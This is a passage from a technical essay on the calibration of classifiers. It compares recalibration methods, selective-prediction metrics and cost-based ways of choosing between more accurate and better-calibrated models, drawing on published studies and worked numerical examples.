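| | Accuracy | 78.6% | 0.791 | 2.0% |
| | Refinement | 78.5% | 0.771 | 1.6% |

Choosing by refinement lowered the log loss by a modest 3% to 4% compared with choosing by log loss, without clearly reducing accuracy. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the choice hardly mattered. Soudry and colleagues' advice to watch the validation error worked fairly well on CIFAR-10, where choosing by accuracy was nearly as good. On tabular data, choosing by accuracy did worse and often left a poor log loss even after scaling.

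Those further tests used boosted trees and two kinds of neural network on 196 tabular datasets. Choosing by refinement helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 cases, at least 1,600 of them used for validation. On smaller datasets, the results were too noisy to show which method was better, and Berta and colleagues warn that their estimate can overfit a small validation set.

### Better calibrated before, worse after

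Recalibration also changes how training methods designed for good calibration compare with ordinary training. In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) compared ordinary log loss with label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on the size of the logits. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a smaller network on 20 Newsgroups, a set of online discussion posts. The table shows ECE before and after temperature scaling.

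| Dataset | Log loss | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.0%, 0.7% | 1.8%, 1.4% | 1.9%, 1.2% | 1.0%, 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4%, 1.0% | 2.7%, 2.5% | 2.9%, 2.7% | 3.0%, 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.5%, 1.35% | 2.3%, 1.37% | 8.1%, 3.9% | 2.3%, 2.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.8%, 3.1% | 5.9%, 5.2% | 13.3%, 2.7% | 3.8%, 3.8% |

Before scaling, the network trained with log loss had the highest ECE on every dataset. After scaling, it had a lower ECE than the other method in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all except the one with the logit penalty on 20 Newsgroups. Two of those 11 differences (with focal loss on SVHN and label smoothing on CIFAR-100) are smaller than the variation between runs. The setup also favored the other methods, because Wang and colleagues chose each one's strength by its ECE on the test data.

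Focal loss looks especially poor when recalibration is an option. At the strengths that gave the lowest ECE, it lowered accuracy from 64.6% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 72.9% to 59.2% on 20 Newsgroups. The scaled log-loss network was more accurate than the focal-loss network and had a lower ECE on all four datasets.

Wang and colleagues think that the gentler training methods destroy information. To estimate how hard each training example was, they recorded the epoch from which the network always classified it correctly. They then looked at each example's largest logit. With log loss, these logits covered a wide range and tended to be larger for easy examples than for hard ones. With label smoothing or the logit penalty, they were close together regardless of difficulty. Mean confidence then matched accuracy, but the logits no longer distinguished hard examples from easy ones, and temperature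 scaling cannot restore that information.

They also tested the opposite approach, designing a loss that gives extra weight to examples the network already classifies well. This loss made overconfidence worse, but after temperature scaling, networks trained with it had a lower ECE than those trained with log loss on both CIFAR datasets. On SVHN, log loss was still better. A team that plans to recalibrate therefore has little reason to discourage high confidence during training, though no single loss suits every dataset.

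### Calibrators that change labels

Methods more flexible than temperature scaling should in principle correct more miscalibration, but they can change the predicted class. Guo and colleagues compared six methods. Isotonic regression maps the model's probabilities to corrected ones using a step function that never decreases, and matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted combination of all the logits. The last column is for a DenseNet, a deep convolutional network.

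| Recalibration | ResNet, CIFAR-100: error, ECE | DenseNet, ImageNet: error, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8%, 16.5% | 22.6%, 6.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 27.8%, 1.3% | 22.6%, 2.0% |
| Vector scaling | 27.8%, 1.3% | 22.5%, 2.2% |
| Isotonic regression | 28.4%, 5.0% | 23.2%, 5.2% |
| BBQ | 28.6%, 5.5% | 47.6%, 3.5% |
| Histogram binning | 34.8%, 2.7% | 48.3%, 4.5% |
| Matrix scaling | 38.8%, 25.5% | did not converge |

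On ImageNet, histogram binning lowered ECE by less than 2 points but more than doubled the error rate, so it would look like an improvement judged by ECE alone.

The damage occurs because engineers extend binning to many classes by fitting a separate correction for each class against all the others. Suppose a network gives cat 0.50 and dog 0.45, but in the held-out data cat is right 42% of the time when it gets 0.50, and dog is right 47% of the time when it gets 0.45. The correction changes the label from cat to dog. If the third class keeps its 0.05, the three numbers now add up to 0.94, so the engineer has to divide them by their sum. *h-calibration* points out that this division can undo the calibration. Binning also gives many classes exactly the same corrected probability, and with 1,000 classes, ties for the highest probability are probably common.

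Matrix scaling fails for a different reason, which is that with many classes it has too many parameters for the validation data. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 validation images to fit them on. It can be a good choice with ten classes, where it has only 110 parameters.

### Strong models on tabular data

A calibrator can also worsen a proper score without touching many labels. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested five calibrators on 21 kinds of classifier for yes/no problems with tabular data. One was Platt scaling, the older relative of temperature scaling, which turns a score $z$ into the probability $\sigma(az + b)$ with two fitted numbers. Beta calibration fits a more flexible curve, and Venn–Abers prediction is a variant of isotonic regression that avoids probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. (The fifth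 method, Pearsonify, made log loss markedly worse.)

| Calibrator | Average change in log loss | Log loss improved in |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% of cases |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% |
| Isotonic regression | slightly higher | not stated |

Platt scaling helped on average, but in any particular case it was no more likely to help than not. Isotonic regression improved the Brier score by 3.7% on average but slightly worsened log loss. It fits a step function that can assign a probability of 0 to an event that then happens. The penalty for such an error is unbounded under log loss but limited under the Brier score.

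Recalibration affected weak and strong models differently, which the averages obscure. It generally improved linear discriminant analysis, an old linear method, and worsened CatBoost, a leading version of boosted trees. Of the four best models by log loss before recalibration, TabICL, CatBoost and the Explainable Boosting Machine seldom gained from it, while TabPFN improved with beta calibration.

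Part of the harm may come from training each recalibrated model on fewer cases, because the data used to fit the calibrator came out of the training data. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of the calibrator itself. The distinction matters little to a user, who would also have to hold out data to recalibrate. Accuracy barely changed, with an average gain of at most 0.008%.

### When the data change

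Guo and colleagues assumed that the validation and test cases come from the same source. If they do not, the temperature is fitted to the wrong data. This happened with EVA, whose ECE on heavily corrupted images rose after scaling on clean ones. Some methods replace labels with a substitute, such as the confidence of the untuned CLIP model, but they need a trustworthy reference.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of recalibration under realistic shift. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts that included mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different stain and wildlife photographs from new places. For each task, they trained six network designs from scratch and fine-tuned four or five large pretrained models, with each of five training losses. They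 then applied ten calibrators and measured ECE and the Brier score on familiar and shifted images.

The most effective change for a single model was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for calibration. About one texture for every ten ordinary calibration images worked well. Adding them improved calibration on shifted images across the tasks, even for medical scans that look nothing like the textures. Plain temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as a recent method built specifically for shift, so the unrelated images probably explain most of that method's advantage.

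On five of the eight datasets, methods that improved calibration on shifted images tended to worsen it on familiar ones, particularly as measured by ECE. This is probably because the textures lower the model's confidence on all images, which helps where the model is overconfident but worsens calibration elsewhere. Recalibration here replaces the trade-off between accuracy and calibration with one between calibration on familiar images and calibration on shifted ones, so an engineer has to guess how far future data will shift.

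Roschewitz and colleagues' practical advice is fairly specific:

- Fine-tune a large pretrained model instead of starting from random weights. Such models were better calibrated under shift with every calibrator.
- If recalibration is possible, special training losses are unnecessary. After it, none consistently beat ordinary log loss.
- If it is not possible, combine label smoothing with a reward for less certain predictions. Under shift, this gave the lowest uncorrected ECE on seven of the eight datasets for models trained from scratch.
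- For a single model, use temperature scaling with some unrelated images.
- For an ensemble, scale each member before averaging, and leave the unrelated images out.

The last point is consistent with Rahaman and Thiery's finding that averaging calibrated networks makes them underconfident. Averaging has this effect on familiar images, where Roschewitz and colleagues also got better calibration by scaling after averaging. Under shift, the networks are overconfident, and averaging offsets this by lowering their confidence. Adding textures as well probably lowers confidence too far.

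Their results also confirm that flexible calibrators are risky. The one method in the main comparison that could change predicted labels tended to lower balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) on both familiar and shifted images.

### One calibrated model or several

Ensembles improve both accuracy and proper scores, but a team with a limited budget may wonder whether calibrating one good network is enough. In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance*, Albzour and Lam (2026) compared ensembling with calibrating a single network, the small transformer Swin-Tiny. They used 962 images of cervical cells in four classes, from normal to cancerous, and set aside 15% of the training images in each round of five-fold cross-validation to fit the temperatures.

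| | Accuracy after scaling | ECE before and after | Brier score after | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny alone | 99.7% | 7.3%, 0.4% | 0.006 | 0.031 |
| Ensemble of two | 99.5% | 8.0%, 0.4% | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| Ensemble of three | 99.7% | 8.4%, 0.8% | 0.008 | 0.028 |

Scaling cut ECE by about 90% or more in every row, while adding ensemble members made no consistent difference. Albzour and Lam conclude that calibration mattered more than ensemble size on this dataset.

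The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is much stronger than the evidence for the second. The single model misclassified three of 962 images and the two ensembles misclassified five and three, so an ensemble had almost nothing to correct. The scaled ECEs are also hard to rank. Even a perfectly calibrated model can have an expected ECE of up to twice its error rate by chance alone. For three mistakes in 962 images, that is about 0.6%, which is larger than the differences between the three scaled ECEs.

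All the networks were underconfident, perhaps because training oversampled rare classes. For both transformers, the best temperature in every fold was 0.25, the lowest value searched, so a lower one might have worked better. Temperature scaling also raised the three-member ensemble's accuracy from 99.5% to 99.7%. Scaling the members with different temperatures can change accuracy because it changes how much each one influences the average, whereas a single temperature applied after averaging cannot.

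### Training the model and the calibrator together

Recalibration after training cannot influence which network the training finds. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, published in October, train both at once, on the same data and with the same loss $L$. The only difference from ordinary training is that the calibrator's parameters $\theta_c$ take smaller steps than the network's parameters $\theta_f$:

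$$\theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c - \lambda_c \nabla_{\theta_c} L, \qquad \theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \lambda_f \nabla_{\theta_f} L, \qquad \lambda_c < \lambda_f$$

They describe this as a leader-follower game in which the calibrator leads and the network quickly adapts to each change in it. The calibrator can be a temperature, a matrix or, in the version they recommend, the network's own last layer. That version adds no parameters and needs no held-out calibration data. It amounts to training the last layer more slowly than the rest, which may work partly because it keeps the logits from growing as much.

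The table shows their results for a 101-layer ResNet.

| | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Log loss | CIFAR-100: accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.5% | 0.64 | 65.0% | 2.98 |
| Temperature scaling afterwards | 90.5% | 0.38 | 65.0% | 1.78 |
| Matrix scaling afterwards | 90.7% | 0.28 | did not converge | did not converge |
| Joint training, last layer | 89.9% | 0.38 | 70.5% | 1.08 |

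On CIFAR-100, joint training was far better than temperature scaling on accuracy and log loss. On CIFAR-10, it was half a point less accurate than temperature scaling and no better on log loss, and matrix scaling did better than joint training on both.

The large gain on CIFAR-100 calls for caution because the ordinary network was weak. Berta and colleagues' much smaller ResNet-18, with a temperature fitted afterwards, reached 73% accuracy and a log loss of 0.98 on the same dataset. The two studies used different training recipes, so the comparison is not direct, but joint training may mainly have made up for a poor recipe. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the last-layer version raised accuracy from 73.5% to 75.0% and matched temperature scaling on log loss. Learning the temperature jointly gave a worse log loss than fitting it afterwards (0.81 against 0.76).

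Joint training is most convenient when one network has many tasks, because each task would otherwise need its own calibrator. On face photographs with 40 yes/no attributes, the last-layer version beat temperature scaling on both accuracy and Brier score for 32 of the attributes.

Joint training did not solve the problem of distribution shift. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the jointly trained ResNet was 68.8% accurate, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary ResNet. Its log loss was also worse, at 1.57, compared with 1.19 for the ordinary ResNet with temperature scaling. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it was 1.8 points less accurate but had a better log loss (2.88 against 3.32).

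## When does worse reliability cost more than extra accuracy gains?

The answer depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that a review by a person costs 1 and always finds the right label, and that acting on a wrong label costs $c$. If a prediction has a chance $p$ of being right, acting on it without review costs $c(1-p)$ on average. That is cheaper than a review when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{c}.$$

A user who trusts the model uses its stated confidence as $p$. If an error costs five times as much as a review, this user acts on every prediction with a confidence above 0.80 and sends the rest to review. The table shows what models A and B would cost this user over the 1,000 cases in the constructed example. In the last column, the user has learned to treat B's stated confidence of 0.99 as 0.87.

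| Cost of an error | Threshold | A | B | B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 600 | 480 | 480 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 750 | 720 | 720 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 850 | 928 | 928 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 950 | 1,136 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 1,000 | 5,400 | 1,000 |

At $c = 5$, the user of model A acts on the 500 predictions made at 0.90. Their 50 errors cost 250, and reviewing the other 500 cases costs 500. The user of model B acts on 800 predictions, whose 104 errors cost 520, and pays 200 for reviews. For any $c$ between about 3.6 and 10, the two users act on these same groups, so the totals are

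$$\text{cost}_A = 500 + 50c, \qquad \text{cost}_B = 200 + 104c.$$

B needs 300 fewer reviews but lets through 54 more errors, so the costs are equal at $c = 300/54 \approx 5.6$. Above that value, the extra errors cost more than the saved reviews.

At $c = 9$, B costs 186 more than A. Miscalibration accounts for 136 of this, because a user who knew that B's predictions at 0.99 confidence were right only 87% of the time would have reviewed all 1,000 cases. The other 50 would remain after perfect recalibration, because A has a group of predictions that are right 90% of the time, which is just accurate enough to act on, and B has no group that accurate. At $c = 7$, recalibration saves nothing, since 0.87 is above the threshold for acting.

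B loses here despite its better Brier score, because that score reflects a much wider range of costs. Fix the cost of an error at 1, so that a review costs $1-t$ for a user with threshold $t$, and average the cost per case over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result is

$$\text{average cost} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Brier score} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{error rate},$$

which is 0.151 for B and 0.175 for A. But half of those thresholds are below 0.5, where an error costs less than two reviews. B is more expensive only at thresholds between 0.82 and 0.99, which is where users with costly errors will be.

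### A ceiling on the cost of miscalibration

Suppose a group of predictions has confidence $x$ but is right with frequency $\rho$. Acting on $x$ changes the user's decision only if the threshold lies between $x$ and $\rho$. The extra cost per case is then $c$ times the distance from the threshold to $\rho$, which is at most $c\,|x-\rho|$. Averaging over all groups gives

$$\text{extra cost per case} \le c \times \text{ECE},$$

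if ECE is computed for each exact confidence level, since wide bins can hide gaps. The ceiling is often far above the real loss. For B at $c = 9$ it is 864 over the 1,000 cases, and the loss was 136.

The ceiling still helps show whether the accuracy gain or the miscalibration could matter more. If nobody reviews any cases, lowering the error rate by $\Delta$ reduces the average loss by $c\Delta$ per case. Tuning CLIP on single test images raised its accuracy by 1.2 points and left it with an ECE of 11.3%, so the loss from miscalibration could be far larger than the reduction from better labels. Moving from a small ViT to a large one lowered the error rate by 7.6 points and left an ECE of only 1.7%, which makes a large loss from miscalibration much less likely.

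### Evidence for choosing the more accurate model

Minderer and colleagues compared pairs of real image classifiers in which one model was more accurate and the other was better calibrated. In one pair, a large BiT model had an error rate 8 points lower than a small one, but an ECE 0.9 points higher. Each model abstained on the images where it was least confident. Each abstention carried a fixed penalty, and each mistake on the remaining images carried a different one. The large model had the lower total penalty at abstention rates up to 70%, for every abstention penalty they tried.

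Minderer and colleagues repeated the comparison for seven more pairs, on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on artistic renditions of the same classes. Most pairs differed in size or length of pretraining. The most balanced pair was the hashtag-trained network and the small ViT compared earlier, which differ by 3 points on each measure. The more accurate model again did better in most practical settings, and the better-calibrated model did better only in a few cases, at very high abstention rates. They concluded that, for these model families and this type of cost function, a practitioner should always choose the most accurate model available.

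In their cost model, however, calibration can have little effect. Both models in a pair abstain equally often, so their abstention costs are the same, and the one that makes fewer mistakes on the images it keeps has the lower total cost. The number of mistakes depends on the order of the confidences, not their values. Squaring every confidence would therefore change a model's ECE but not its cost.

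If users review the least confident 20% of each model's cases, 140 of model A's errors get through, compared with 104 of model B's. Fewer of B's errors get through until users review about 41% of each model's cases. But a user who trusts the stated confidences at $c = 9$ reviews 500 of A's cases and only 200 of B's, which eliminates B's advantage.

Minderer and colleagues' result therefore applies well to a clinic that can review a fixed share of its scans each day, or that sets its threshold by checking errors on labelled data. It may not hold for the insurer in the earlier example, whose threshold is a stated confidence of 0.95. It may also not hold if the data change after the threshold is set, or if some mistakes are much more serious than others. Minderer and colleagues warn that real cost structures are complex and may lead to different results.

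### Ranking right predictions above wrong ones

In selective prediction, a model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, but it lowers selective risk only if wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

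The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. The area under it (AURC) averages the risk, and a lower value is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the form for a test set of $n$ cases, sorted from most to least confident:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{E_i}{i},$$

where $E_i$ is the number of errors among the $i$ most confident predictions.

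A calibrated model can still have a poor risk-coverage curve. The version of model A with constant confidence has an ECE of 0 but a risk of 20% at any coverage. AUROC, called separation in the language-model results, is a common measure of ranking alone. It is the chance that a right prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one, and it is 0.66 for A and 0.59 for B. B is worse than A at flagging its mistakes, so its lower refinement error came from making fewer of them.

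### How label smoothing damages the ranking

Some training methods improve accuracy and calibration but make this ranking worse. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2021), in *Unified Evaluation Of Neural Network Calibration & Refinement*, trained the same convolutional network on CIFAR-100 in several ways. The table gives averages over three runs. The ranking loss is a training loss designed to give right predictions higher confidence than wrong ones.

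| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1% | 19.1% | 0.852 |
| Label smoothing | 72.9% | 5.8% | 0.815 |
| Mixup | 73.1% | 6.9% | 0.830 |
| Ranking loss | 71.5% | 12.5% | 0.881 |

Label smoothing clearly improves on ordinary training in accuracy and ECE, but a user who wants to filter out mistakes would be better off with the ordinary network or the one trained with the ranking loss, which had the lowest accuracy of the four.

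Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found the same damage in larger networks. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and another network to label every pixel of street scenes, changing only the amount of smoothing. Smoothing slightly reduced risk when the networks answered everything, but soon increased it as coverage fell. If a user tolerated errors on only 1% of accepted ImageNet photographs, the smoothed networks could accept almost none.

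The harm was greater on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and examined the 9,088 predictions in the most confident tenth. With ordinary training, 168 of these were wrong. Label smoothing raised the number of errors to 470 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 905 with $\alpha = 0.3$. Most of the additional errors were on sketches.

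They trace the problem to the gradients. Let $q$ be the true chance that the predicted class is right, and $K$ the number of classes. Compared with ordinary training, label smoothing adds a downward push on the predicted class's logit of

$$\alpha\left(q - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.095 for a prediction with a 95% chance of being right and 0.040 for one with a 40% chance. Label smoothing therefore holds down confidence more on predictions that are likely to be right than on those likely to be wrong, which makes the two harder to tell apart. This fits Wang and colleagues' observation that the logits of smoothed networks no longer distinguish easy examples from hard ones.

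Xia and colleagues could undo much of the damage without retraining. They subtracted the mean logit $\bar z$ from each logit and ranked predictions by

$$\max_k \frac{z_k - \bar z}{\lVert z - \bar z \rVert_p},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ is a measure of the logits' overall size and $p$ is a number they chose on held-out data. In smoothed networks, wrong predictions have larger top logits than right predictions with the same softmax confidence, and this score lowers the rank of predictions with large top logits. The labels stay the same, so a user keeps the gain in accuracy. For networks trained without smoothing, the correction made little difference.

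### Accurate models that cannot find their mistakes

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, measured 523 published ImageNet classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) than the transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. But EfficientNet's accepted predictions were never more than 95% accurate at any confidence threshold, whereas the transformer's were more than 95% accurate whenever it accepted fewer than half of the images. A user who could tolerate 5% errors could therefore automate nearly half of the images with the transformer and none with EfficientNet. The best transformer for this purpose was 99% accurate on the 47% of images where it was most confident.

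Xia and colleagues point out that many of the models that did badly in such surveys had used label smoothing, often because standard ImageNet training recipes include it. Label smoothing is therefore a likely cause, although the models also differ in other ways.

Across the survey, better-calibrated models (lower ECE) tended to be better at ranking (higher AUROC), but the correlation between ECE and AUROC was moderate (−0.44). Within DLA, a family of convolutional networks, larger and more accurate models had worse ECE and better AUROC. Within XCiT, a family of transformers, they had better ECE and worse AUROC. A team that chose among DLA networks by ECE could therefore pick the wrong one for selective prediction.

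Recalibration can improve ranking only a little. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a model with an ideal one of the same accuracy $a$ that accepts all its correct predictions before any wrong ones. The ideal model makes no errors until coverage reaches $a$, and beyond that its accuracy is $a$ divided by the coverage. At 50% coverage, an ideal version of model A would be 100% accurate, while the real one is 90% accurate, a gap of 10 points. Any recalibration that keeps the confidences in the same order leaves this gap unchanged.

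Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling lowered ECE every time but barely changed the gap. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging changes the order of the predictions. An ensemble may therefore suit selective prediction even if averaging makes it underconfident, as long as the user sets the threshold from its actual errors.

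Galil and colleagues found temperature scaling more helpful, with AUROC improving in most of their models. It tended to improve in models that needed a temperature below 1 and more often got worse in those that needed one above 1. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 with ordinary log loss are usually overconfident and need a temperature above 1, which may explain why Rabanser and Papernot saw so little benefit.

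### Summary measures that disagree

AURC gives a lot of weight to mistakes made with high confidence. An error on the most confident prediction raises the selective risk at every level of coverage, most of all at the lowest. With 1,000 cases, that error adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this excessive. They also show that AURC can get worse when accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides by all $n$ cases instead of only the accepted ones:

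$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{E_i}{n}.$$

This measure is the chance that a case is both wrong and accepted, averaged over all levels of coverage. An error at the top of the ranking now counts only twice as much as one in the middle. Traub and colleagues used both measures to rank 13 ways of computing confidence on six datasets, and the two rankings differed substantially on five of them.

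The two measures also rank A and B differently. AURC is slightly lower, and so better, for A (0.131, against 0.133 for B), while AUGRC is lower for B (0.068, against 0.075 for A). Both rankings are valid, because B does better when an error counts as much as five reviews and A does better when it counts as much as nine.

AUGRC adds nothing to AUROC when the predictions themselves are the same. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, uses the identity

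$$\text{AUGRC} = a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is accuracy. If two confidence scores belong to the same predictions, $a$ is the same for both, so the two measures must put them in the same order. In one of the study's tests, the whole curve favoured one score while a single operating point favoured the other by 8.2 points, though that difference could have been noise.

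Galil and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models that predict share prices. One is right 95% of the time and always states 0.95. The other is right only 40% of the time, but states 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. A user of the 40% model can avoid every mistake by ignoring the predictions at 0.4, but ECE, log loss, Brier score and AURC all fail to show this advantage. If those cases go to review instead, the 40% model requires 600 reviews per 1,000 cases, while acting on every prediction from the 95% model leads to 50 mistakes. The 40% model is therefore cheaper once a mistake costs more than 12 reviews, but only for a user who has learned that its predictions at 0.6 are always right.

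### When mistakes differ in cost

So far we have counted every mistake equally, but a wrong medicine dose does more harm than a wrong answer to a practice algebra problem. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 15,000 test questions a separate penalty for failure. Half of the questions have an answer, and a model should refuse the other half because they lack information or rest on a false premise. To set the penalties, the researchers had language models repeatedly compare sets of four questions and pick those where a failure would do the most and the least harm. People checked a selection.

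A right answer or a justified refusal earns 1, a wrong answer loses the question's cost $L$, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2. If an answerable question has a chance $p$ of getting a right answer, answering earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, so the model should answer when

$$p \ge \frac{L-2}{1+L}.$$

The confidence threshold is 0.50 for a question with $L = 5$ and 0.86 for one with $L = 20$, so no single threshold suits both.

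Lei and colleagues tested 20 language models and summarised each one's results in a utility score from 0 to 1.

| Model | Right answers to answerable questions | Refusals of the others | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 76.4% | 0.668 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered far more questions correctly than GPT-5 but had a slightly lower utility score because it also answered more questions that it should have refused. GPT-5 responded appropriately slightly more often across both halves combined, which explains its higher score without considering the penalties for errors. Those penalties do matter for Claude Haiku 4.5, which responded appropriately more often than GPT-5 (71.2% against 70.2%) but still scored much lower.

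Letting models reason before answering raised accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 points for all four models tested, but it also made all of them less likely to refuse questions they should have refused. The utility score rose from 0.699 to about 0.73 for GPT-5.6 Luna and fell from 0.748 to 0.691 for MiMo V2.5. These results depend on the mix of questions. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, which is true of few real users' questions, so the test probably exaggerates the value of caution.

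### People who decide with a model's advice

In many settings a person makes the final decision. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, model a user who either accepts a recommendation or solves the task alone. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one loses $\beta$, and solving the task costs $\lambda$. If the person alone is right with probability $h$, a rational user accepts when the model's confidence is at least

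$$h - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}.$$

With $h = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.75, the same as when one error is as bad as four reviews. The user ignores the recommendation when the model's confidence is below the threshold, so accuracy on those cases doesn't help the team. A model that is less accurate on doubtful cases but gets more of the confident ones right could therefore help the team more.

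Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected utility instead of minimising log loss. On an artificial dataset built to show the effect, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3%, but the utility of the team's actual decisions rose from 0.593 to 0.654. The evidence from four real datasets, on credit, reoffending and hospital deaths, is much weaker. Expected utility, which depends on the probability the classifier gives to the true class, rose in six of eight tests, but the utility of actual decisions fell in all eight.

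An exhaustive search over simple two-feature classifiers found some with higher actual utility on two of the real datasets, but the gain was less than 0.01. In theory, then, the most accurate model is not always the best one for a user to work with, but a better one was hard to find on these datasets. The experiments involved no people, only a simulated user who trusted the model's confidence completely.

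Real people respond to confidence less predictably. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), participants who saw the AI's confidence followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants rejected advice more often when the AI was underconfident, and this rejection was linked to a smaller gain in their accuracy. Underconfidence can therefore waste part of a model's accuracy, even though it seems safer than overconfidence.

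Better calibration does not always lead to better decisions either. The review *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes user studies in which people tended to do better when shown confidences skewed away from the calibrated values. One likely reason is that people discount advice, so exaggerated confidence brings their reliance closer to the appropriate level.

The review also gives a theoretical reason, which is that people often have information the model lacks. In the earlier two-hospital example, the model's confidence of 0.80 was calibrated overall, but its predictions were right only 64% of the time at the second hospital. Suppose one error is as bad as having to review four predictions. A doctor there who trusts the 0.80 will accept 200 predictions, and the 72 errors among them are as bad as 288 reviews, which is more than the 200 reviews needed to check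 every prediction. For such a doctor to rely on the model's confidence safely, it has to be calibrated separately for each level of the doctor's own confidence, which reflects the extra information.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this idea with a card game. About 400 people in four groups played with an AI whose confidence was aligned with their own to different degrees, and the degree of alignment affected how useful the AI was. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) instead adjusted the confidences displayed by a calibrated model, using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. People who saw the adjusted values made better decisions. An earlier study reviewed in that paper found that a model's stated and actual accuracy influenced people's trust more than its confidence did, so users may follow an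 accurate but overconfident model even in cases where it is least reliable.

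## How should accuracy and reliability be weighed when choosing a model?

Accuracy and ECE do not show what a model's mistakes will cost, so a team that has several candidates needs a longer procedure:

1. State the decision that the model will support, and what errors and reviews cost.
2. Keep separate data for training, calibration, selection and final testing.
3. Recalibrate every candidate in the same way.
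4. Measure accuracy, a proper score, calibration overall and by group, errors at the intended threshold, and all of these under the expected shift.
5. Discard dominated models, meaning those that another candidate matches or beats on every criterion and beats on at least one.
6. Choose among the rest by expected cost, or by minimum requirements if some failures are unacceptable.

### The decision and its costs

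The best model for one use can be a poor choice for another. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) sorts uses by whether people can decide each case on its own and whether they know in advance the threshold for acting. For example, an insurer that can review any claim needs calibrated probabilities, whereas a clinic that can review only 50 scans a day mainly needs a good ranking of the scans.

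The threshold should depend on the consequences of mistakes. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between conservative and advanced surgery. At the often recommended threshold of 10%, they accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour. Discussions with clinicians in several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, so a team may have to state a range.

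This step is still necessary when a model is well calibrated. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues point out that a model can stay well calibrated after deployment and still harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will die, and doctors therefore withhold a treatment that would have saved some of them. The patients die, so the model looks well calibrated.

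### Separate data and equal recalibration

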